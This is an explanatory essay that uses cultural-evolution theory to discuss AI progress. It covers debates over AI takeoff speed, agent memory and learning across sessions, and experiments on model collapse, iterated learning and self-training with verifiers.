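Kulveit disputes the biological premise in *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough*, pointing out that many animals pass on more than genes. Young animals imitate their parents, acquire microbes and hormonal signals from them, and grow up in surroundings that earlier generations changed, such as ponds behind beaver dams. Monkeys also have mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey acts and when it watches another do the same. Kulveit takes these as evidence that animals can pass on a lot through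 imitation. Mirror neurons are weak evidence of how much a monkey learns by watching, but the examples make it unlikely that other species had no way to pass on learning.

Pope answered that these channels had reached their limits. They give each generation a fixed head start, whereas human culture lets the inheritance keep growing. In the stock model, other animals stay at a low plateau, while humans have enough feedback to leave it. This fits the evidence but doesn't explain why only humans left the plateau.

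Kulveit suggests that humans' sudden gains could have come from discovering something specific rather than from transmitting more knowledge. In a hypothetical world where anyone who repeats one exact string of 128 bits can cast a useful spell, an animal might easily be able to transmit 128 bits and still never come across the right ones. If it did, its fortunes would change suddenly. Symbolic language may have been a discovery of this kind.

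Evidence from living humans cannot settle the question, because about ten thousand generations of genetic evolution have since adapted them to culture. Children's exceptional ability to learn from adults may be a result of the change rather than its cause. Kulveit compares treating it as the cause to explaining the origin of chihuahuas by supposing that their wolf ancestors were unusually loyal and harmless.

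Pope had argued that forecasters should ignore evolution if they understand what caused the human jump and that cause is absent from AI development. Kulveit denies that they understand it. This objection undermines Pope's confident dismissal of evolution, but it weakens the original argument just as much, because forecasters who can't explain the human jump can't recognise a similar threshold in AI. The objection doesn't affect Pope's point about computing power, since anyone can check how much learning developers waste without knowing anything about early humans. However, finding little waste would rule out only one kind of jump.

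### Whether developers could overlook a similar change

In 2021 the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano debated Christiano's earlier essay on "takeoff", the period in which AI transforms the world. Christiano expected world output to double over four years, growing about 19% a year, before it first doubled in a single year. Yudkowsky expected takeoff to come without that slower doubling as a warning.

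Christiano argued that evolution never selected chimpanzees for making technology or accumulating culture, so simple improvements in those abilities could go unused for a long time. Progress looked sudden once selection began to favour them. Developers select AI systems for usefulness all along, so he argued that usefulness should rise more smoothly. Yudkowsky replied that this explains why AI might differ from the human case but not why its progress would be smooth. In his view, the relatively few genetic changes separating chimpanzees from humans, who can build nuclear plants, show that small changes in design can have enormous effects, and AI developers might also find such a change.

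In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Richard Ngo asks why other animals have so little culture. Ngo gives a 45% chance that the main reason is that selection did not directly favour cultural skills, as Christiano's argument requires. Ngo gives a 40% chance that such skills are not very useful until a species is close to humans in other ways, and 15% that they are too complex to have evolved earlier. Ngo uses copying fidelity as an example of how usefulness can rise steeply, but usefulness still increases smoothly with fidelity, as in the stock model without feedback.

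Ngo also doubts that developers will notice every simple improvement, since the field neglected neural networks for years after a critical book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert. These odds are one person's rough guesses, and Ngo moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff. Still, Ngo's doubts point to a weakness in Christiano's argument. Selection for usefulness smooths progress only in abilities that developers measure, and most tests measure what a model can do today rather than how well its successors could build on its work.

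A related argument is based on Henrich's account but is more reassuring. In this argument, cultural accumulation is a "zero-to-one" change: a species goes from having none to having a little, and then its power grows explosively. A system that accumulates culture slightly faster than humans would not repeat that leap, because it would join an economy that already accumulates knowledge, much as a brilliant professor or many new workers would.

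This matches the threshold in the stock model, which a lineage can cross upwards only once unless it falls back. But further gains after the crossing can also matter a great deal. Humans already had cumulative culture when the Industrial Revolution raised growth about tenfold. The argument also assumes that AI systems will be only slightly better than people at accumulating knowledge, which is what the two sides disagree about.

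### What a single case can support

The human case shows that species whose brains are built on much the same plan can differ vastly in collective power. Anyone who claims that small changes in design always have small effects has to account for this difference. The case cannot show how often small changes have large effects, because forecasters chose it for its dramatic outcome and nobody has counted the species that came close to a similar gain but stalled.

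The human case also cannot separate causes that changed together. Brains, language, fire, group size and copying all developed over the same long period, and nobody can rerun it with one of them held fixed. Farming provides a little more evidence because people took it up independently in about six places. This suggests humans were likely to start farming under the right conditions, although all the groups belonged to one species and most of them started after the same ice age. Cumulative culture on the human scale has arisen only once. For AI, the human case is mainly useful for suggesting mechanisms to look for, and the most concrete of these is a large store of unused learning.

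### Learning that AI systems still discard

Kulveit proposes a candidate. If a user explains something new to GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, and then opens a new chat, the model no longer has that information. In its developer workshop *Agents that remember* (2026), Anthropic likewise said that an agent loses everything it learned when its user closes the session. If one running copy learns that a program has an undocumented fault, for example, every other copy must discover the fault for itself.

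In October 2025, Patel put Pope's argument to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, saying that models automatically get the cultural loop that humans took so long to build. Karpathy answered "Yes and no". He said that models train on shared text but have no equivalent of passing notes to one another. He imagined a giant scratchpad that a model edits as it works, or books that models write for other models, but thought that current models were too much like gifted children to create a culture.

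Developers can now buy something close to the scratchpad. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes files that outlast a session and that several agents can share. According to the announcement, agents at Rakuten made 97% fewer first-pass errors with this memory. The announcement does not compare early sessions with later ones, so errors could have dropped once rather than continued to fall.

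Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) provides better evidence. It tests "dreaming", in which a model rereads its notes between sessions, checks them against records of what happened, and corrects and reorganises them, without any change to its weights. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic's model Claude played the video game *Pokémon Red*. Claude wrote down the wrong location for a building and kept returning to a route it had already covered. It got through after dreaming corrected the note, while a version that kept the error never did.

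In another of Anthropic's tests, Claude organised about 350,000 company documents over 128 sessions, and its accuracy on 25 test questions rose from 13% to 48%. The gains accumulated across sessions, but the documents were fixed, so accuracy has to level off once Claude's notes cover them.

How much a model gains from notes seems to depend on its ability. After about 10,000 steps of the game, an older model, Sonnet 3.7, had written 413 files and won one badge, while Fable 5 had kept about ten files and won four. Fable 5 is a better player in any case, so its notes may not explain the difference. But Yang (2026), writing for the Chinese site DoNews, reports a similar difference in a test with database questions. Sonnet 4.6 recorded only untested guesses, whereas Opus 5 recorded rules it had checked. This supports Karpathy's view that models needed to mature before they could build a culture.

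An agent with a poorly maintained memory can do worse than one with no memory. Bronsdon (2026), in *The State of Agent Memory*, cites a test with changing facts in which an agent that only added to its memory scored 0.21 and one with no memory scored 0.31. Agents can also fail to retrieve what they have stored. Lorica (2026), in *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep*, describes a system that had stored the right rule for recurring puzzles but retrieved it on only 40 of 154 occasions. Lorica recommends comparing an agent with an identical one whose memory is wiped between tasks, because an agent can solve 95% of its tasks without improving. If developers adopted such tests, they would be selecting for the ability to accumulate knowledge, and Christiano's argument for smooth progress would apply to that ability.

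Nobody has measured how large this reserve is. The number of sessions overstates it, because a thousand copies that discover the same fault add only one piece of knowledge. Developers are also drawing on it in stages, as memory products improve and models get better at using them, which makes gradual gains more likely. But unlike a dead person's memories, the log of a closed session can survive on a server. Kumar (2026), in *The bitter lesson for agent memory*, found that strong models did as well by searching their raw logs as they did with dreaming. Developers who keep logs and have their users' permission could therefore return to years of old sessions when a better method appears.

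A larger change would come if models could safely learn from each session by updating their weights, because one copy's discoveries could then reach all the others without anyone retrieving the right note. The main obstacle is that neural networks tend to lose old knowledge as they learn new things. In the Sequoia Capital podcast *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, the reinforcement learning pioneer Rich Sutton calls this forgetting "totally curable". Sutton and Khurram Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. If they succeed, AI would come closer to the gain Pope describes in humans, which came from using learning that had previously been wasted. This would also overlap with one of Pope's routes to very fast progress, in which AI systems gather their own training data.

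## Experiments on chains of models trained on earlier models' text

An agent that learned from its own sessions would train partly on text it had written. Researchers have run experiments on this kind of training since 2023, mostly with small models and chains of about ten generations. When each model learns only from the previous model's output, later models lose knowledge, starting with rare knowledge. Researchers disagree less about this loss than about how often models outside experiments will be trained this way.

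### Replacing old data or keeping it

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) further trained OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million weights, on Wikipedia articles. They then had it continue passages from those articles to produce a dataset of the same size, and trained the next model on that dataset instead. Given a passage about English church towers, the first model wrote about church architecture, while the model nine generations later listed jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

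Shumailov and colleagues called this decay model collapse. In the early stage, a model loses rare content. In the late stage, its output barely resembles the original data and is often much less varied. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original articles in every generation's training data, performance fell only slightly.

Chance alone causes some of the loss. Suppose a word appears once in a large corpus and a model learns the frequency of every word perfectly. If the model then writes a new corpus of the same size, the word has a 37% chance of not appearing in it, and later models cannot recover it without fresh data. The word has about a 14% chance of surviving 12 generations. A word that appears five times has a 52% chance, and one that appears 50 times is almost certain to survive. Imperfect training adds errors to this drift.

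In the main experiment, each synthetic dataset replaced the data before it. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared this with adding the new text to all the earlier data. They trained small language models from scratch on simple children's stories, and each generation wrote as many new stories as the original collection contained. Error on unseen stories rose over the generations when new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the stories accumulated. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original collection, so the experiment measured how far the models moved from their starting text rather than from human writing.

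Accumulation also gave each model more data, but this does not fully explain the difference. Lineages trained on equally large datasets written entirely by the latest model still got worse, though more slowly. A simple linear model shows why. Errors in the table are relative to the first model's error, which is set to 1.

| What each generation trains on | Error added at generation *t* | Total after 100 generations |
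|---|---|---|
| Latest synthetic data, fixed amount | 1 | 100 |
| Latest synthetic data, growing amount | 1/*t* | 5.2 |
| All data so far | 1/*t*² | 1.6 |

When all data stay in use, the newest text makes up a smaller share of the total each time, so its errors matter less. The total error never exceeds 1.64, however long the chain runs. The result was less clear for images of faces, where error kept rising slowly even when all data were kept, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses.

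Accumulating data in this way does not amount to cumulative culture. Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026), in *From Collapse to Improvement*, show that training on old data plus synthetic data cannot make later models better than the first, because the mixture adds no new information about the world. They also calculate the effect of adding fresh data at every generation. If each generation trains on a new corpus of the same large size, the lineage's error settles at 5.3 times the first model's error with 10% fresh data, 2.0 times with 30% and 1.3 times with 50%. If the corpus also grows without limit, the error falls towards zero for any constant share of fresh data. Under their assumptions, a lineage can therefore improve on its first model even when most of its training data are synthetic.

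### Why researchers disagree about collapse

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, went through 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse:

1. Error on real data rises catastrophically.
2. Error is higher at all than it would be with real data alone.
3. Error grows without limit over the generations.
4. The variety of outputs shrinks towards zero.
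5. Additional training data no longer improve models at the usual rate.
6. Whole kinds of data disappear or blur together.
7. Rare examples disappear.
8. Models produce things that the original data would never contain.

Two teams can therefore read the same graph and reach opposite conclusions. In one experiment with an image generator, error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The team that ran it called this collapse, in line with definition 2. Gerstgrasser and colleagues, using definition 3, cited the same graph as evidence that the model had avoided collapse. The experiment with OPT-125m is also ambiguous. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that in its 2023 version, error rose at first and then settled between 12.5% and 50% above the first model's. This is not collapse by definition 3, but later models wrote sentences that the first would never have written, which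 meets definition 8.

The definitions also involve very different timescales. In the simplest mathematical model, a lineage eventually produces one output forever, after a time proportional to the amount of data. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that with all the world's public text, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of this total collapse. Yet in the same mathematical model, a word that appears only once can vanish in the first generation, so a lineage can lose rare knowledge quickly while still far from total collapse.

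Schaeffer and colleagues expect real lineages to lose some rare content but not to fail catastrophically, because developers do not delete the old web each time they train a model. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, describe collapse as inevitable without real data and generally irreversible. The two positions differ partly because Schaeffer and colleagues assume that developers keep real data. But developers cannot train on everything they keep. *Collapse or Thrive* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) compared three workflows, including one that trains each model on only a sample of the accumulated data. Error appears to stabilise in that workflow too, but as of 2025 nobody had proved that it must.

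In *When Models Don't Collapse*, Barzilai and Shamir (2025) identified conditions under which accumulating data prevents collapse. The main one is smoothness, meaning that a small change in a model's parameters changes its output only slightly. Under this and some other standard conditions, every model in the chain stays close to the truth even as the original data shrink to a vanishing share of the total. Each generation has to supply enough text, but the required amount grows very slowly with the length of the chain.

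Without smoothness, collapse can happen in the second generation even when all the original data are kept. Barzilai and Shamir construct a case in which the true data lie between 0 and 1 and the first model is almost perfect, except that it gives a tiny probability to values between 2 and 3. It has a fixed chance of producing at least one such value. If it does, the next model can fit that value extremely well by placing a narrow spike on it, so it shifts a substantial share of its probability there. Barzilai and Shamir call their examples artificial and think that neural networks mostly meet the smoothness condition, at least approximately.

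### Lossy copies and outdated copies

Most of this research assumes that the world stays the same while models copy one another. Le drops that assumption and distinguishes two ways copied knowledge loses value. Copying can degrade knowledge that is still true, as in Henrich's account of lost skills in Tasmania. Knowledge can also be copied exactly but no longer be true because the world has changed, which is the problem behind Rogers's paradox.

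In Rogers's model, the best behaviour changes from time to time. People who learn for themselves always find the current best behaviour, but doing so takes effort. Copiers avoid that effort but may pick up an old behaviour. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 and the effort of finding it takes away 0.3, so learners get 0.7. While most people are learners, most copied behaviour is current, and copiers average more than 0.7. As copying spreads, more of the copied behaviour is out of date, until copiers are right only 70% of the time and do no better than learners. The paradox is that everyone then averages 0.7, the same as if nobody copied.

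Le puts both kinds of loss into one equation. Let *f* be the chance that fresh data supply an item of knowledge, *s* the chance that copying preserves it, and *u* the chance that the truth about it changes in one generation. If a lineage has a share *q* of the items right, the share in the next generation is *f* + (1 − *f*)*s*(1 − *u*)*q*. Items that fresh data do not supply must survive copying and also still be true. In the long run, the share settles at

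*q** = *f* / (1 − (1 − *f*)*s*(1 − *u*)).

With *f* = 0.4 and *s* = 0.8, a lineage in an unchanging world ends up with 0.4 / 0.52, or 77% of the items. If a tenth of the items change in each generation, this falls to 0.4 / 0.568, or 70%. The other items are all missing in the unchanging world, but in the changing one, Le's companion equation implies that the lineage gives outdated answers for about 6.5% of all items. Neither *s* nor *u* has a threshold here, because the equation is a version of the stock model without feedback. But if fresh data supply nothing, the lineage eventually loses everything unless copying is perfect and the world never changes.

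### Lineages trained on two books

Le first trained simple models, which predict each word from the previous two, on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* and Melville's *Moby-Dick*. Such models write badly, but their vocabulary can be counted exactly. Each generation trained on 30,000 words and punctuation marks. The table shows the results for Darwin after 12 generations. "Rare words" are those outside the 1,000 most frequent, and perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts human text, so a larger increase is worse.

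| Training text in each generation | Rare words left | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic only | 20% | 7.7 times |
| 10% fresh | 49% | 2.8 times |
| 30% fresh | 75% | 1.6 times |
| 50% fresh | 86% | 1.3 times |
| All past data kept | 100% | 1.3 times |

The lineages for Melville lost almost the same shares of their rare words. Drift accounts for nearly all of the loss. Le replaced the trained models with random draws of words, weighted by their frequency in the previous corpus, and this predicted the share of rare words in every generation to within 0.03. The 30% of fresh text alone supplied 40% of the rare words, which is the value of *f* in the worked example, so the example's 77% is close to the 75% that Le measured.

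Drift did not explain the results for OPT-125m. Le had the models write without human prompts so that no human text could re-enter the chain. After ten generations on purely synthetic text, perplexity had risen from 47 to 102, and 59% of the rare words remained, compared with the 33% expected from drift. With 30% fresh text, perplexity levelled off at 56 and 81% of the rare words remained.

The difference probably arose because every generation started from the original pretrained weights, which still encoded words that had dropped out of the training text. Le tested this with summaries of research papers written after OPT-125m's pretraining. Lineages that restarted from the pretrained weights lost some ability to predict rare words and then levelled off. Lineages in which each model inherited the previous model's weights did worse and were still declining after ten generations.

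### A world of 2,000 changing facts

New text mostly adds to old text and seldom makes it false. When Le kept replacing human-written text with later text, OPT-125m lost hardly any more than it did in a static world. Testing Rogers's mechanism required facts that could become wrong, so Le invented 2,000 people, each living in one of 50 cities, and moved a set share of them to other cities between generations. The training text included sentences about where these people lived, with some people mentioned hundreds of times and others about once.

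Le compared lineages that restarted from pretrained weights with lineages that inherited their weights. The table shows the share of correct answers in late generations when 30% of the text was fresh, with the share of outdated answers in brackets. The last column is for lineages that trained only on fresh text.

| People who move per generation | Restarted weights | Inherited weights | Fresh text only |
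|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19% (0%) | 65% (0%) | 55% |
| 10% | 18% (3%) | 50% (8%) | 53% |
| 40% | 12% (8%) | 28% (21%) | 53% |

When nobody moved, the lineages with inherited weights gave more correct answers than models trained only on fresh text, because each generation added what it learned to what its predecessor had learned. This is a small example of knowledge accumulating along a lineage through stored weights and new observations, with little contribution from copied text. When many people moved, the same lineages retained many old addresses. They still gave more correct answers than restarted lineages, even at the fastest rate of change, but their lead shrank and they fell far behind models trained only on current text.

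Le measured *f* and *s* in the static world and set *u* to the known rate of change. In restarted lineages, the equation then predicted the share of correct answers to within about 0.02 on average for people whom the text mentioned rarely or moderately often. Too little was lost in the static world to estimate *f* and *s* for the most frequently mentioned people. The equation failed for inherited weights, which do not lose a fixed share of their contents each generation and which new facts can overwrite directly.

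### Filters that favour likely text

Developers usually filter synthetic text before training on it, and a bad filter can do more harm than none. Le had OPT-125m write twice as much text as needed and kept the half that the model rated most likely. After ten generations, only 5% of the rare words were left, compared with 57% when Le kept a random half. The output also became far more repetitive, with 267 distinct three-word sequences per 1,000 words instead of 940. Keeping a random half gave the same results as using no filter. As the theory of conformist copying predicts, a preference for typical text removes rare items faster than chance does.

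For the simple word models, filtering by the model's own ratings did no harm, probably because those ratings distinguish poorly between whole sentences. Choosing text that a model of human writing found likely was much worse and kept 2% of Darwin's rare words. Favouring rare words kept 56% of them but increased perplexity 12-fold, because it also kept the errors around them. A filter therefore needs to distinguish rare but correct text from rare mistakes, which it cannot do by frequency. Tests of correctness can do this, but Le did not try any.

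### Who supplies the fresh data

People have to supply fresh data, but they have less reason to find things out for themselves when they can ask an AI model. Le adds these people to the theory by treating the AI model as what people copy in Rogers's model. What they write, including answers they got from the AI model, becomes training data for the next AI model.

If the effort of finding something out reduces a person's payoff by 0.3, people keep switching to the model until it is right only 70% of the time. Better architecture or more data doesn't change this figure, because people rely more on a more accurate model. If 5% of facts change per generation and copying is perfect, about 12% of the training text must come from people who found things out for themselves to keep the model at 70% accuracy. If models write 30% of the text directly, about 18% of people must find things out for themselves.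 Imperfect copying raises these percentages, and means that some people must find things out for themselves even if no facts change.

The result that nobody benefits depends on everyone having the same cost of learning. When costs differ, people with high costs gain from the model. Low-cost checking helps more: if users can test an answer at a cost of 0.05 and find out the truth when it fails, the model settles at 93% accuracy and the average payoff rises from 0.70 to 0.93. Le derived these results mathematically and checked them with simulated people. Whether real users would reduce their own research in this way is unknown, and they might write about different topics from the ones they ask a chatbot about.

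### What a lineage drifts towards

Drift and outdated copying explain what a lineage loses but not what replaces it. Iterated learning, a theory from research on the evolution of language, offers one explanation of the replacement. In an iterated-learning chain, each learner infers a language from what the previous learner said, and the next learner then learns from what this one says.

*Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) assumes that learners reason by the rules of probability. Each learner starts with the same prior, the probability it gives each language before hearing anything. It then hears some data, calculates each language's probability given the data (the posterior), and picks a language at random with those probabilities. Over many generations, the chance that a learner picks a particular language approaches that language's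 prior probability, whatever language the chain began with.

Suppose there are two languages, A and B, and every learner gives A a prior probability of 0.8. Each learner hears one signal, which matches the speaker's language 90% of the time. A learner that hears an A signal gives A a probability of 0.97, and one that hears a B signal gives it 0.31. If the chain starts with a speaker of B, the next learner has a 10% chance of hearing an A signal and a 90% chance of hearing a B signal, so it adopts A with a probability of 0.1 × 0.97 + 0.9 × 0.31, or about 0.37. Over the next two generations, the probability rises to 0.57 and then 0.68, and it continues to approach 0.8.

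Less accurate copying makes the chain converge faster but doesn't change its limit. If signals are right only 60% of the time, the probability of A reaches 0.78 after one generation, but the limit is still 0.8. Fresh data do change the limit. If B is correct and 30% of the signals come from the world instead of the previous speaker, the chain settles at a 0.60 probability of A. The learners' shared bias still pulls them away from the truth, but less strongly.

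If learners always adopt the more probable language instead of picking at random, signals that are right 60% of the time are too weak to make them choose B, so every learner from the next generation on speaks A. A developer who makes a model produce only its most likely text could strengthen the model's biases in a similar way.

The theory is compatible with drift. *Neutral evolution* (2011) describes a proof by Reali and Griffiths that one kind of Bayesian chain behaves exactly like drift in a population. But language models are only roughly Bayesian, and *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) notes that neural networks in general are still far from the ideal learners the theory assumes. So the prediction that a lineage will come to reflect its models' built-in preferences needs testing.

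### Structure that rises and then falls

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) ran the largest such test in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, using LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, two language models with about seven billion weights each. In every generation, the current model wrote 50,000 passages, and the researchers trained a new copy of the original model on the passages they kept. They ran ten generations under three conditions: keeping all the passages, keeping a random 70%, and keeping the 70% that a larger model rated most useful for answering questions, drawing consistent inferences and writing summaries.

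The experiment measured how systematic the language was, that is, how closely similarity in meaning went with similarity in grammatical form. For example, two sentences about giving something to someone usually share a sentence pattern. Human text scores about 0.43 on this measure. The table shows the results for LLaMA-2-7B.

| Condition | Start | Generation 3 | Generation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
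| Usefulness filter | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.48 |

The random filter ended at 0.33, which is statistically indistinguishable from no filter. Mistral-7B showed the same pattern, with a peak of 0.48.

A theory in which models only get worse does not predict the early rise. Guo and colleagues explain it with earlier research on human chains. Learners with limited data favour simple, regular patterns, so at first the language becomes more orderly. If nobody needs to use it to communicate, it keeps getting simpler until it loses distinctions that carry meaning. Plural endings, for instance, might first become regular and then disappear. Filtering for usefulness prevents this loss.

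Other changes fit the same account. The share of regular verb forms in a test set rose from 62% to 87%. The models replaced "wrung" with "wringed" by the third generation but mostly kept "went", which is much more common. Constructions that depend on context, such as rhetorical questions, disappeared after about four generations on average, while basic sentence patterns lasted almost nine. When Guo and colleagues passed on only 5,000 passages, the peak came in the first or second generation, much as poorer signals speed up the chain in the two-language example.

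The early rise could also have come from cleaning up noisy web text. To test this, Guo and colleagues started another lineage from artificial text without any irregularities. Its score still rose, but only from 0.52 to 0.54, before falling to 0.33. Clean-up therefore cannot explain the whole effect, though it may account for much of the larger rise in the main experiment. The two lineages ended close together, as the theory predicts. Kalish and colleagues (2007) likewise found that chains of people learning relations between quantities converged on the same kind of relation from different starting points.

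It is less certain that the filter worked because it selected for usefulness. The judge was a model with 13 billion weights, nearly twice as many as the writers had, so it may have supplied knowledge that they lacked. A model from a different family gave a similar result, which makes a shared preference for familiar wording a less likely explanation. But the experiment had no condition in which the larger model selected text for some other quality. Le's results suggest that selecting for typical text would have worsened the outcome, which supports Guo and colleagues' interpretation without proving it.

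### What small models and short chains leave unsettled

The largest models in these experiments had seven billion weights, and leading developers train on far more text than any of the lineages used. More text doesn't remove the problem of rare items, because the chance of losing a word depends on how many copies of it there are, not on the size of the corpus. A bigger model may copy its predecessor more faithfully, including its mistakes. None of the experiments used larger models in later generations, as commercial developers do. In a lineage that grew this way, overall scores could rise while rare knowledge disappeared.

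In Le's restarted OPT-125m lineages and all of Guo and colleagues' lineages, every generation started from the same pretrained weights, which can restore some of what copying loses. The results may therefore not apply to a lineage that pretrains every model from scratch on synthetic text. Gerstgrasser and colleagues did train from scratch, but on stories for young children, which contain few rare facts to lose.

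Ten generations may be enough to judge the near future, since they would take more than three years at one release every four months. But they are too few to establish an endpoint, because the systematicity scores of the unfiltered lineages were still falling when the experiment stopped. Their similar scores in generation 10 could reflect a shared limit, or the two declines could have reached similar values by coincidence.

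Some measures can also miss the damage. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) describes how the total for a rare category can stay stable or grow while its most characteristic examples disappear, because distorted examples from common categories get counted in it. For example, a developer who counted only how often a model mentioned a rare disease might not notice that its descriptions of the disease had come to resemble those of a common disease.

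Nearly all of these chains also had a fixed target, either an original text or a set of facts that somebody else supplied. The best a chain could do was therefore to lose nothing, or to approach the truth as fresh data came in. These experiments can measure how quickly copying loses knowledge, but they cannot show whether a lineage could discover something in neither its original text nor its fresh data.

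## Experiments on self-training with a verifier

A verifier can help a lineage discover things that nobody supplied. A program that checks whether a proof is valid or a piece of code works can identify a correct answer that appears nowhere in the training data, and the lineage can then build on it.

Self-training with a verifier repeats four steps:

1. The model writes many answers to each problem in a set.
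2. The verifier checks the answers.
3. Training makes the answers that passed more likely.
4. The updated model starts again, on the same problems or new ones.

In terms of cultural evolution, the first three steps are variation, selection and transmission. STaR trains only on the text that passed, while reinforcement learning, now a standard way to train reasoning models, also uses the failures. In a common version, the model answers a problem several times, and training makes each answer more or less likely depending on whether it scored above or below the group's average. If four of 16 attempts pass, those four become more likely and the other 12 less likely. If all 16 fail, the model learns nothing from that problem, as *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) explains.

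### The gap between generating and checking

The self-training loop works only if the verifier can recognise answers that are better than the model's usual ones. It often can, because checking an answer tends to be easier than generating one, as with a sudoku.

*Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) found that a small model could produce many correct answers that it could not pick out. The model calculates eigenvalues, a set of numbers that characterise a matrix. Its standard answer was within 1% of the truth for 20.2% of the matrices. When it listed 50 candidate answers, at least one was that accurate for 60.4% of the matrices, but the candidate it rated most likely was that accurate for only 19.2%.

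Researchers use pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts at a problem succeeds, to measure what a model can produce. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, pass@K is 1 − (1 − *p*)^K. Suppose a model solves each of two problems in 5% of its attempts. After training, it solves the first in 90% of its attempts and never solves the second. The table shows the average pass@K for the two problems.

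| Attempts per problem | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 45% |
| 8 | 34% | 50% |
| 64 | 96% | 50% |

The trained model is much better on the first attempt, but with 64 attempts the untrained model solves more problems. A crossover like this suggests that training made some of the model's existing solutions common and removed others. If a trained model instead still leads with many attempts, it has probably gained solutions that the untrained model could hardly ever find.

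### Training with and without a checker

Feng and colleagues trained the eigenvalue model on 200,000 correct examples and had it generate answers for millions of new matrices. A new model trained on 10 million unchecked answers, 50 times the original data, did worse than the model that had generated them. When a perfect checker kept only answers within 1% of the truth, accuracy nearly doubled. A checker that rejected roughly half of the wrong answers was enough for the new model to start outperforming its predecessor.

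They also proved that the quality of the checker can have a threshold. Take questions with only two possible answers. The model is wrong with probability *p*, and the checker passes right answers with probability *φ* and wrong ones with probability *ψ*. Right answers outnumber wrong ones in the training data if (1 − *p*)*φ* is greater than *pψ*, which means that

*p* < 1 / (1 + *ψ*/*φ*).

Without a checker, the model has to be right more than half of the time for the next model to learn the right answers. If the checker passes every right answer and a tenth of the wrong ones, the model can be wrong up to 91% of the time. In theory, the next model becomes perfect if the current model's accuracy is above the threshold and learns the opposite of the truth if it is below. The switch is this sharp partly because the theory assumes unlimited data and only two possible answers, so all wrong answers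 to a question are the same.

A model that is better at a task is not necessarily better at checking the results. In another experiment, Feng and colleagues had the language model Llama-2 write news summaries. Llama-3 wrote better summaries, but using its ratings to select among Llama-2's worked about as well as selecting at random. Selecting by Llama-2's own ratings worked better, and the model trained on those summaries outperformed the original. Llama-2's ratings favoured likely text, a preference that did great harm in Le's ten-generation chains. But Feng and colleagues ran only one round, and they attribute the gain to the new human-written articles that the selection brought in.

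### Converging on what the verifier knows

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, studied the effect of an imperfect verifier over many rounds of self-training. Their mathematical model uses linear regression, which estimates how strongly each input affects an output. The verifier has its own estimate of these effects and accepts any example that fits it closely enough. The model being trained is given only the verifier's decisions about its examples, not the estimate.

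When a model has learned from few examples, much of its error comes from variance, the chance differences between estimates learned from different samples. The verifier reduces variance by rejecting examples far from its own estimate. If that estimate is wrong, the accepted examples shift the model in the same wrong direction every round, which adds bias. At first the reduction in variance can outweigh the bias, but later there is little variance left to remove and the bias remains.

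Suppose the true value is 10, the verifier's estimate is 9, and the model starts at 14 because it had too little data. If each round halves the distance to the verifier's estimate, the model moves to 11.5, 10.25, 9.63 and 9.31. Its error falls from 4 to 0.25 in two rounds and then rises towards 1. A stricter verifier speeds this up but does not change where the model ends up. The model settles on the true value only if the verifier is unbiased, and a strongly biased verifier leaves it further from the true value than it started. The endpoint therefore depends on the verifier's estimate, rather than on the learners' shared prior as in the chains studied by Griffiths and Kalish.

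Yi and colleagues found similar patterns in real models. They trained an image generator on only 500 handwritten digits and then retrained it for 40 rounds, each time on the 10% of its images that a verifier rated most realistic. The generator reached 21.2 on a standard measure of distance from real images, not far from the 17.6 of a generator trained on 60,000 real digits. But the verifier had been trained on those 60,000 digits, so it supplied information the generator lacked. With verifiers trained on fewer digits, progress stopped early or reversed. A small language model that wrote news summaries, with a verifier that compared each summary with one written by a person, also improved and then levelled off within 15 rounds.

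A verifier is therefore a source of fresh data, even if it only accepts or rejects. How much a lineage can improve depends on what its verifier can judge. A verifier trained on 60,000 digits contains limited information about digits, but the rules of logic or of a programming language determine the answers to far more questions than anyone has answered. A lineage that converges toward what a verifier based on such rules would accept would have a lot of room to improve.

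Stricter checking can also make a model worse. In *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, Sheen and Zhou (2026) analysed a verifier that measures each example's error exactly and accepts the example if the error is below a limit. When training updated only some of a model's parameters, lowering the limit first reduced the model's error and then increased it, because too few examples passed. Some randomness in the model's answers helped, just as selection needs variation in Henrich's theory. With too little randomness, the examples that passed tended to be those the model already got right.

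### Amplification or compounding

A lineage of models can improve with a perfect verifier and still never exceed what its first model could have done with enough attempts. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (Strozzi, 2026) tested this with an exact verifier and no stronger model in the loop. Strozzi calls the result amplification if the gains do not accelerate and the trained model, at its normal number of attempts, stays below what the starting model can do with many. The result is compounding if the gains accelerate or the trained model rises above that level.

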